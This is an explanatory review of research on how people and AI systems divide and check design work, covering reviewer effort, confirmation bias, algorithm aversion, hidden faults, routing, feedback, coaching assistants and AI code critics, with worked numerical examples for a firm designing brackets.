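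Some of the loss of variety may be avoidable. In the contest Boussioux and colleagues studied, telling the AI to make each idea different from the previous ones produced better results than asking for each idea independently. Ju and Aral found no loss of variety among people who kept their conversation with the agent on the task. A firm could also have some staff write down ideas before they consult the AI.

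### When an AI scores the designer's work

Another reason advertisers want variety is that they can run many ads at once and let the platform match each one to the people likely to respond. A Japanese design company follows this strategy, and its designers typically each finish about nine ads a day. For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of these designers about working with an AI that judges their ads.

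The AI, which the researchers call AdScoreAI, reviews ads that people design, rather than the other way around. It predicts how well an ad will perform, based on data from about 100,000 past ads. The designer sees her ad's score beside that of the campaign's best-performing current ad. Designers call a higher score a "win", and if her ad scores lower, she normally has to keep changing it until it wins.

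Before the AI score was introduced, designers made a rough draft and refined it as they saw fit. Now they upload several versions at each step and keep the one that scores best, so the AI influences their choices throughout the design process. A designer can't submit an ad that scores below the benchmark, even if she prefers it. If the ad scores above the benchmark, she decides whether it is good enough to submit. The client can ask for changes, but no other designer normally reviews the ad.

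Ogawa and colleagues report that the score can make designers more efficient and give them an objective check on quality, but that it conflicts with their judgement and professional norms. They recommend explaining the scores and being clear about what the AI can do. Some of the researchers work for the parent company that developed the AI, and a manager selected the designers for interview. The study doesn't compare the ads' performance with and without the AI, so it can't show augmentation or synergy.

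Choosing the highest of several scores also risks picking an ad that the AI has overrated. Suppose a designer makes ten equally good versions of an ad, and the AI's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 7.7 points too high on average, and that version will win only because of the error. The company will find out if the ad gets few clicks, but not if the AI underrated another ad that would have done well, because losing ads don't normally run.

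## Why do reviewers approve bad designs and reject good ones?

Reviewers approve bad designs when they barely look, when the AI's answer influences what they look for, or when the fault can't be seen by looking. They reject good designs when they distrust the AI or misjudge what they see. A remedy for one kind of error can make the other worse. For example, warning reviewers that an AI makes mistakes may raise both their detection rate (s) and their wrong-rejection rate (f). Most experiments on these causes use forecasts or yes-or-no questions, which have known answers, so applying their results to designs takes some care.

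### When the AI is usually right, people look less

Checking takes effort, and it changes the result only if the AI has got something wrong. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, built a model of this problem, in which a person and an AI both look for the best of several options. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability E. The person finds her own favourite with probability e, which depends on how hard she works. If she has the final say, she picks her favourite when she has found it and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation. She keeps working until a little more effort would cost her as much as it brings her:

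marginal cost of effort = b(1 − βE)

Here b is what her favourite is worth to her, and β is the share of that value she still gets if the AI's choice goes ahead. She has less reason to work when the AI is more reliable or its choices suit her better. If the AI has the final say, the right-hand side falls to b(1 − E), because the AI overrules her whenever it finds an answer, so people try harder when the decision is theirs.

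Suppose β is 0.8 and her favourite gives the firm 90% of the best possible value. With Athey and colleagues' example cost function and b set to 1, her effort is 1 − 0.8E. Without an AI, she always finds her favourite and the firm gets 0.90. An AI with E = 0.5 reduces her effort to 0.6 and the firm's expected value to 0.74. The firm gains from the AI only if E is above 0.9. This example overstates how well she does alone, since nobody succeeds every time. But it shows why Athey and colleagues think a firm could sometimes prefer a less reliable AI, or even one whose recommendations the person dislikes and will work to avoid.

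In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 freelance recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and decided whether the applicant's maths was good enough for an interview. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey, so every decision had a correct answer. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AIs, and those with an AI knew how accurate it was. They all practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

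| AI | Time per application | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 s | — | 72.3% |
| Right 75% of the time | 30 s | 53% | 75.4% |
| Right 85% of the time | 19 s | 74% | 74.4% |
| Right over 99% of the time | 19 s | 85% | 84.8% |

(The figures for recruiters with AI are estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters.)

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which fits the theory. But it isn't clear that they clicked on more of the applicant's details, and recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI.

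Accuracy was 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.5). The worse AI had a larger advantage on a ten-point score that also took account of recruiters' confidence, but that result was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). In a critique of the experiment in *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) notes that the two groups also read different descriptions of their AI. The 85% AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the 75% AI as having performed "well" and made "some". If the wording made recruiters more careful, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously.

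Collins also points out that the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time without any recruiters, so they would have made better decisions by accepting all its recommendations.

The averages in the table imply that recruiters overturned roughly 52% of the 85% AI's mistakes and 22% of its correct recommendations. For the 75% AI, the same calculation gives 95% and 31%. The 95% figure is hard to believe, because recruiters got 72% right by themselves, and small errors in the averages would change it a lot. Still, both rates seem to have been lower with the better AI, which would fit with recruiters checking less.

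A reviewer who stops checking the designs approves everything, so s and f both fall to zero and the result is the same as if the AI worked alone. Making less effort can therefore waste the money spent on review, but it can't by itself make the result worse than the AI's own. If people who can only accept or reject designs do worse than the AI alone, they must be rejecting too many good designs.

Reviewers of designs also have an incentive to check less, perhaps a stronger one, because checking a bridge takes far longer than reading a job application. But an engineer who seals the plans has to answer for them, while the recruiters risked only a small bonus. A design reviewer may also wait years to learn whether she was right, so she could misjudge how much checking the AI needs. Reversing a wrong yes-or-no recommendation always gives the right answer, but a rejected design needs a replacement,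 which may also be bad. At the software company that doubled its output of code, approvals without comment doubled along with the workload, but either a shortage of time or a loss of effort could explain that.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

A hard-working reviewer can still miss a fault if she mostly looks for signs that the design is right. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Anchoring is a related tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If an AI presents a bracket with a map of its stresses, an engineer may study the areas marked in red and never ask whether the AI used the right load.

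In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 UK freelancers 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

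Participants' own research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. But an argument can contain several true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion. For example, an AI can calculate stresses correctly for the wrong load. Another possible explanation is that questions that misled the AI also misled people who were reading the same kinds of sources. An experiment could separate these explanations by having some participants do their research before they see the AI's answer.

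Another ten people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers. They got 73% right, about the same as the people who had seen them, but their scores varied much more. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have pulled both strong and weak participants towards the AI's score of 75%, which would lower both s and f. Ten people are too few to be sure, and the experimenters recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random.

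Recchia and colleagues tried several remedies. Half of the 106 participants received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research, but they did no better than the rest. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would help a non-expert. In the second wave of the experiment, participants earned $15 for each correct answer, and their confidence in the AI's wrong answers still rose.

Showing people both sides was more promising. In a separate experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with an older model, GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly beforehand. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Across all the questions, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the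 researchers found no reliable overall benefit.

Across both groups, people reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong, a detection rate of about 38%. In 20 of those cases, the AI had argued for the right answer during the conversation. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that people also rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers. When an AI is right three times out of four, people beat it only if they correct its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones, and here they did so at about twice the rate.

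A firm could adapt the two-sided approach by asking for the strongest case against a design before the reviewer decides. In the Bun rewrite, Sumner similarly had some copies of Claude look only for reasons the new code was wrong.

### Distrust after a mistake

People also reject advice they have good reason to accept. Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters that their AI was right more than 99% of the time, and let them confirm this in practice. They still went against it on about 15% of applications, and were wrong nearly every time.

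Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm that is imperfect but better than a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have seen the algorithm do better than the human. People who hadn't seen the algorithm perform mostly chose it. That helps to reconcile the finding with *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

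People may judge algorithms more harshly partly because of what they are used to. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) investigated this in two studies with 1,199 participants. A similar reaction might have contributed to engineering students' preference for conventional-looking drones, though the drone study didn't test for it.

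Distrust of the AI mainly raises f, the rate at which reviewers reject good designs. An engineer who once caught an AI leaving out a bolt hole may start to reject sound brackets, though she may also look harder and catch more bad designs. In Dell'Acqua's model, distrust never does harm, because a distrustful person checks more and her checks are always right. Real checks can be wrong, and if the AI is already good, a small rise in f can outweigh the benefit of the extra detections.

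A well-known remedy is to let people change the algorithm's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants knew that a statistical model's predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. They chose between the model's forecasts and their own, and earned more if the forecasts were accurate.

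| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| **Laboratory experiment, 288 people** | |
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| **Online experiment, 816 people** | |
| Change nothing | 47% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
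| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

The amount of control hardly mattered. Most people didn't use all the control they had, and those who could adjust forecasts by 2 percentiles changed them by only 1.3 on average. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model and were more willing to use an algorithm again.

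People who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors, but mainly because more of them used the model. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies often found that people's adjustments made forecasts worse. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts can still reduce error, because a tight limit on the changes also limits the damage. If people's own forecasts are off by 25 percentiles on average and 47% of people use the unaltered model, the average error is 21.5 percentiles. If instead 68% use the model and each of them makes its forecasts worse by 1.3 percentiles, the average error is 20.8.

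A small change can do more damage to a design than to a forecast. Adjusting a forecast by 2 percentiles can add at most 2 percentiles of error, but moving a hole by two millimetres could ruin a bracket, and changing one character could crash a program. A firm that lets reviewers make small changes so that they will accept more designs would need to repeat its tests after each change. Otherwise reviewers might wrongly reject fewer designs but spoil good ones by editing them.

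The effect on acceptance also needs more confirmation. *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2024), a later paper with the same main title, repeated the test and only partly confirmed the earlier results. Letting people choose how to train the algorithm also reduced aversion, but letting them change its inputs didn't. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found in five studies with 1,167 participants that people used an algorithm more when it was labeled as "learning". A label can't improve an algorithm's output, so it helps only if people were using the algorithm too little.

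Anchoring on an AI's answer can help weak reviewers avoid mistakes of their own, although it can also keep strong reviewers from noticing the AI's mistakes. In a laboratory experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, one group saw a model's forecast for each student and could change it freely. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for the group that forecast without seeing it, and they avoided the largest errors.

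### Faults that nobody can see

Some faults don't show in a drawing or a page of code, however carefully and fairly a reviewer reads it. A bar may look thick enough and still buckle, or a program may fail only when thousands of people use it at once. A bad design with a hidden fault looks just like a good one, so a reviewer rejects it at the same rate, f. If v is the share of bad designs with a visible fault, and d is the share of those that she catches, her detection rate is

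s = vd + (1 − v)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives s − f = v(d − f). If half of the bad designs have only hidden faults, her ability to tell good designs from bad ones is halved. The table shows the effect on two invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Visible faults caught (d) | Good designs rejected (f) | s if all faults are visible | s if half are visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
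| Novice | 50% | 30% | 50% | 40% |

When half of the faults are hidden, the expert's lead in detection shrinks from 40 points to 10, but she still wrongly rejects far fewer good designs than the novice does. In reality, she would probably also see some faults that the novice can't.

Experts may also be more willing to overrule an AI, which helps only if the AI is wrong often enough. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who said they had considerable experience gained about 3 percentage points in accuracy from the AI that was 75% accurate, while the others gained less than half a point. With the AI that was almost always right, the experienced recruiters were right 84% of the time and the others 87%. These differences are small and could be due to chance.

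People's advantage over an AI may depend on knowing things it doesn't. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a chatbot beat both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The researchers suspect that the successful participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. This strategy helps less as AI comes to know more of what people know.

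Faults may also become harder to see as AI improves. Many of the people who corrected GPT-3.5 did so by noticing that it had contradicted itself, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this won't work on an AI that is wrong but consistent. If improvements to design tools remove the obvious mistakes first, most of the remaining bad designs will have hidden faults. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of bad designs even though they are as skilled and careful as before.

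Reviewers need tests for hidden faults. Suppose the expert's firm adds a load test that finds 80% of hidden faults and never fails a sound design. Her review and the test together would then catch 86% of bad designs, up from 50%. Reading carefully enough to catch every visible fault would raise her rate only to 55%. It is also hard to act on a suspicion without a test. For example, the students who doubted that the best-scoring drone would fly had no way to find out.

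A test covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. The Bun rewrite lowered the limit on how many long filenames could be stored, yet it passed all its tests, presumably because no test stored enough of them to exceed the new limit. A programmer who knew that some real projects store that many could have asked for such a test, even if she would never have spotted the fault by reading the code.

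## Which ways of dividing the work make the combination stronger?

The most promising arrangements either give each kind of task to the person or the AI, whichever does it better, or involve the person before the AI has settled on a design. Telling reviewers how their past decisions turned out may also help. The evidence is thin, because most experiments compared one way of working with AI to another and never tested the AI alone.

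### Sending each job to the person or the AI

With routing, a rule decides for each job whether the AI or a person does it. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, treat this as a choice between two expected losses, where a loss measures how bad an error is. If c is the cost of a person's time, the system should ask her only if

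expected loss from the AI's answer − expected loss after asking the person > c

Suppose a firm needs 100 brackets, 60 for routine sites and 40 for unusual ones, such as old buildings without reliable drawings. The AI's designs are good 95% of the time for routine sites and 50% of the time for unusual ones. The engineers' designs are good 80% of the time for routine sites and 75% of the time for unusual ones. The AI alone would produce 77 good brackets and the engineers alone 78. If the AI designs the routine brackets and the engineers design the unusual ones, they produce 87 good brackets, achieving synergy without reviewing each other's designs.

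The firm has to recognise an unusual site before the work starts. If its rule sends 20% of each kind of bracket to the wrong party, the total falls to about 83. Assigning each bracket by coin toss gives 77.5. If the AI were better at both kinds, sending any brackets to the engineers would lower the total.

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, add the option of having a person and an AI work on the same task. In their model, a firm should automate more when people and AI are good at different tasks, and have them work together more when they complement each other within a single task. They checked the model on data from people classifying images with and without AI. When both kinds of complementarity were present, the best plan had the AI classify relatively easy images alone, people classify relatively difficult ones alone,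 and the two work together on images where they performed about equally well. The plan accounts for limited human time, since each easy image the AI handles frees a person to work on a harder one.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The paper concludes that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI. A revision from August 2026 reports the same two mistakes.

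Radiologists judge what is already there, whereas an engineer can change a bracket or send it back to the AI for another attempt. Review may therefore help more with designs than the radiology result suggests. That result is still a firm reason to doubt that showing an engineer the AI's answer will help her.

What the engineer sees when she receives a job may matter too. Gao and colleagues cite work by Bondi and others, who found that people can do better if they are told that the AI has passed a case to them but don't see its prediction. A firm could try the same with unusual brackets by giving the engineer the brief without the AI's draft.

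### Who has the idea and who writes it up

A firm can also split a single job. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, compared three ways of splitting a writing task. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. They randomly assigned the students to an arrangement for the second story:

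| Arrangement | Who had the idea and outlined it | Who drafted and edited | Similarity to the group's other stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI | AI | 0.78 |
| Human Creativity | Student | AI | 0.71 |
| Copilot | Both | Both | 0.74 |
| No AI (first day) | Student | Student | 0.65 |

In the first two arrangements, students could accept or reject what the AI wrote. Students in the Human Confirmation group were also told not to contribute their own ideas.

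Four people rated each story from 1 to 7. Between the two days, the change in overall quality was 0.43 points worse under Human Confirmation than under Copilot and 0.27 points worse than under Human Creativity, though the second gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Human Confirmation didn't save extra time, since students reported similar total times in all three groups. Students who had written well without AI did worse under Human Confirmation than under the other two arrangements.

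These students could only prompt and approve, so their stories come close to what the AI would have written alone. This suggests that the Copilot students improved on the AI of the time. But Hosanagar and Ahn report only that quality in the other two groups did not fall below that of the students' unaided stories, which doesn't show that it rose. The model they used is also several generations old.

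In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) used a newer model, GPT-4.1, and got a different ranking. In their first experiment, 486 British participants suggested new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors, and four experts from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas. In the second, 640 people proposed products under £40 for university students, and students rated them. The table shows how the quality of the ideas differed from that of ideas by people without AI, in standard deviations, and gives two of the participants' own ratings from the first experiment.

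| What the AI did | Quality, car parts | Quality, student products | Feeling that the idea was theirs (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked questions | +0.36 | +0.49 | 5.7 | 60 |
| Offered suggestions | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) | 5.2 | 58 |
| Rewrote the person's idea | +0.55 | +0.50 | 5.0 | 41 |
| Chatted freely | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | 5.0 | 50 |
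| Nothing (no AI) | — | — | 6.1 | 57 |

Everyone who had AI in the first experiment used the same model, so whether it helped depended only on how the work was arranged. People who could chat with it freely did no better than people without AI.

Ideas that the AI had rewritten got the highest ratings for car parts, although people contributed little to them. People supplied an initial idea of up to ten words, and in 18 of the 20 conversations that Maier and colleagues coded, they accepted the AI's version without developing it further. The question group's ratings were only slightly lower, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment didn't test the AI without a person's idea, so it can't show synergy.

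The question group's ideas were more varied than the rewritten ones in both experiments, which matters to a firm that will develop only the best of many ideas. Raters' willingness to buy the student products averaged 2.51 for the question group, 2.50 for ideas the AI took through several rounds, 2.34 for ideas from people without AI and 2.24 for ideas the AI rewrote once. The paper's discussion credits the single rewrite with higher purchase intent, but its average was the lowest of the four.

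Letting the AI lead means different things in the two papers, which is why they seem to disagree about it. In the car experiment, the "model-led" AI developed an idea that a person had given it. This is closer to Hosanagar and Ahn's Human Creativity than to Human Confirmation, in which the AI also chose the idea. In the story experiment, the arrangement that kept people out of the first step was the disappointing one. But supplying the first idea isn't enough by itself, because people in the suggestion group did that too and gained little.

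### Learning how past decisions turned out

A reviewer can divide the work better if she knows where she and the AI each tend to make mistakes. Berger and colleagues re-analyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and compared studies in which participants learned the right answer after each case with studies in which they didn't. Only 10 of the papers had conditions with this feedback.

| What participants received | Results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
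|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

(The last two rows are subsets of the first two.)

Explanations were associated with synergy only in studies that also gave feedback, and feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people check whether the AI is reliable. An engineer might learn, for example, that joints the AI describes confidently are often weak. Without feedback, she may believe a fluent explanation of a weak joint.

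This is a comparison across studies, and none of them randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen easier tasks or better-matched people and AI. The differences stayed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study features one at a time, but there are only 24 results, and the interval for those results includes zero.

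In three studies with data on individual decisions, participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them if they had useful signals about its accuracy. But following it more closely can't by itself produce synergy.

Feedback works best when it is prompt and accurate. An advertiser can have click counts within days, while a bridge engineer may wait decades to learn whether a design was sound. The engineer could get quicker feedback by writing down her verdict on each design before a load test and comparing it with the result, but she would learn only about faults the test can find.

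### Questions that help and a protocol that didn't

Generative design tools need a precise specification before they start, and engineers new to them often get it wrong. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a voice assistant could help. Twenty mechanical designers, all new to Autodesk's generative design software, used it to design a bracket for a ship's engine. They specified the loads, the materials and the spaces to keep clear, and the software produced around 20 candidates in about 30 minutes.

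Each designer worked with one of three kinds of assistant or with none. One assistant only asked questions. Another prompted designers to plan and sketch, and also made suggestions. Experts from Autodesk controlled the third and could help in any way except by telling designers what to do. The researchers gave each finished bracket a point for each of five requirements, such as structural strength and room for the bolts.

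| Support | Designers | Average score out of 5 | Brackets that passed the strength analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Planning, sketching and suggestions | 5 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Autodesk experts | 5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| None | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

All five designers without support had specified the load incorrectly. If support made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance that all five would be among the nine whose brackets failed.

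The best questions made designers picture the bracket in use. When the assistant asked one designer how the bolt clearances would affect servicing, he looked at the preview, saw that a socket wrench wouldn't fit and added space. Another had put the engine's weight on the wrong side of the bracket, and corrected it when the assistant asked which side held the engine.

The assistant's questions could also do harm. One designer had specified the load correctly but changed it for the worse when the assistant asked what would happen if the load were wrong. Another explained a mistaken assumption aloud and became more attached to it.

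The assistants were people typing messages that a synthetic voice read out. The first author controlled two of the three assistants. The people typing knew the common mistakes in this task and watched for mismatches with the brief. The experiment therefore shows that a designer using AI does better with a knowledgeable coach, but not whether an AI could be that coach. The AI-written research questions that Recchia and colleagues gave their participants made no difference. The coaching experiment also had no human-alone or AI-alone arm.

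Requiring people to follow set steps led to worse results in a field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 194 pairs of employees 30 minutes and access to Microsoft Copilot to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half could work however they liked, while the others had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

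Of the 97 pairs that worked freely, 93 produced a plan, and those plans averaged 15.6 points out of 22. Of the 97 that worked under the protocol, 71 produced a plan, and those averaged 10.7 points.

Some of that gap may have other causes. The free pairs worked in the morning and the protocol pairs in the afternoon. The AI that graded the plans also tended to give longer ones higher scores, and the free pairs wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 for the protocol pairs. Adjusting for length reduced the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Farach and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, calculate that the effect of time of day would have to be about three times the largest found in earlier research to explain the whole gap.

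Many pairs also didn't follow the protocol. Of the 62 protocol pairs whose plans and working methods the researchers could match, 23 couldn't meet and 17 met but used Copilot separately. The 22 that followed it averaged 12.5 points, still well below the free pairs. Pairs weren't randomly assigned to these groups, but the result suggests that failed video calls were only part of the problem. Copilot had to draft from a conversation without background on the business, and the meeting used up time that the free pairs could spend on the plan.

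The coaches in the bracket study responded to what each designer was doing, while the protocol required every pair to follow the same steps. That difference may explain why the coaches helped and the protocol apparently didn't, though the tasks and participants also differed. A firm would be wise to try a protocol on a few teams before making it compulsory.

### Critics that point to likely faults

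An AI can examine a finished design and show the reviewer where to look, instead of coaching the designer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise AI-written code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the person's contribution was to reduce wrong rejections.

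That contribution can be valuable when the AI's designs are already good. The invented reviewer caught 60% of bad designs and wrongly rejected 20% of good ones, and replacing what she rejected lowered the share of good results from 95% to 89%. Suppose a critic flags 80% of bad designs and 30% of good ones, and the reviewer looks only at flagged designs, agreeing with 80% of the correct flags and 15% of the false ones. She now catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of bad designs and wrongly rejects 0.3 × 0.15 = 4.5% of good ones. The share of good results rises very slightly, from 95% without review to 95.2%, and she examines only about a third of the designs.

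Having an AI critic flag faults for a human reviewer works only if she judges each flag on its merits. If she believes most of them, she will reject many good designs. She will also miss every fault the critic misses, and a critic built on the same model as the designer may well overlook the same faults. A firm could check for missed faults by having her read a few unflagged designs.

Designers may not act on a warning even when it is correct. In the bracket study, two designers trusted their own intuition and never fixed their load specifications, even though the assistant had pointed out the problem and suggested how to correct it.

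Programmers already use AI critics widely, as in the Bun rewrite and at the company that He and colleagues studied. Neither case shows how much the critics improved human review, because nobody compared reviewers who had them with similar reviewers who didn't.

### Testing one's own process

The firm with 100 brackets to design could choose among several of these arrangements. Suppose its engineers catch 60% of bad designs when they review the AI's work, wrongly reject 20% of good ones, and replace every design they reject. Suppose also that the AI's success rate for unusual sites rises from 50% to 70% if the engineers first answer questions about the site. All of these numbers are invented.

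| Arrangement | Good routine brackets (of 60) | Good unusual brackets (of 40) | Total | Engineers' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 48 | 30 | 78 | 100 designs |
| AI alone | 57 | 20 | 77 | None |
| Engineers review every AI design | 56 | 28 | 84 | 100 reviews, 29 designs |
| Engineers design the unusual brackets | 57 | 30 | 87 | 40 designs |
| Engineers answer questions first, then the AI designs | 57 | 28 | 85 | 40 sets of answers |

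All three combinations beat both baselines here, but a real firm wouldn't know the success rates. To learn whether its process beats the AI alone, it needs to score both on comparable briefs, using a standard that doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions, such as a load test and a check that the bracket fits the site. The AI-alone version should include any automatic checks the firm would use if it had no reviewers. Otherwise the comparison will make the engineers look more useful than they are.

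If engineers review finished designs, measuring how well the AI does alone takes little extra work. The firm keeps the AI's original version of every design, including those the engineers later reject, and tests it alongside the final version. With the numbers above, it would need about 210 briefs to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain from 77% to 84%. If it instead gave some briefs to the AI alone and others to the full process, it would need about 470 in each group, because differences between the briefs would add noise.

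If engineers answer questions before the AI starts, its saved drafts already contain their help, so the firm has to run the AI a second time on the original brief. To learn whether the questions themselves help, it also needs a group of engineers who write their specifications without the questions.

To test routing, the firm needs to give the same briefs to the AI and to engineers who can't see the AI's designs, and record which does better on each kind of site. Routing gives each job entirely to one or the other, so the firm can calculate from these results how well a routing rule would have done, without running a separate trial. It should then check the rule on new briefs, in case the pattern in the first set was luck.

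The human-alone arm is the expensive one, and a firm can skip it if it only wants to know whether its reviewers improve on the AI. The firm needs that arm to claim synergy, or to find out whether it would do better without the AI.

The firm also has to repeat the AI-alone test when it changes models. If a new AI made good brackets for 80% of unusual sites instead of 50%, it would produce 89 good brackets by itself. The firm would get 87 if it kept the old routing rule, which gives those sites to the engineers.
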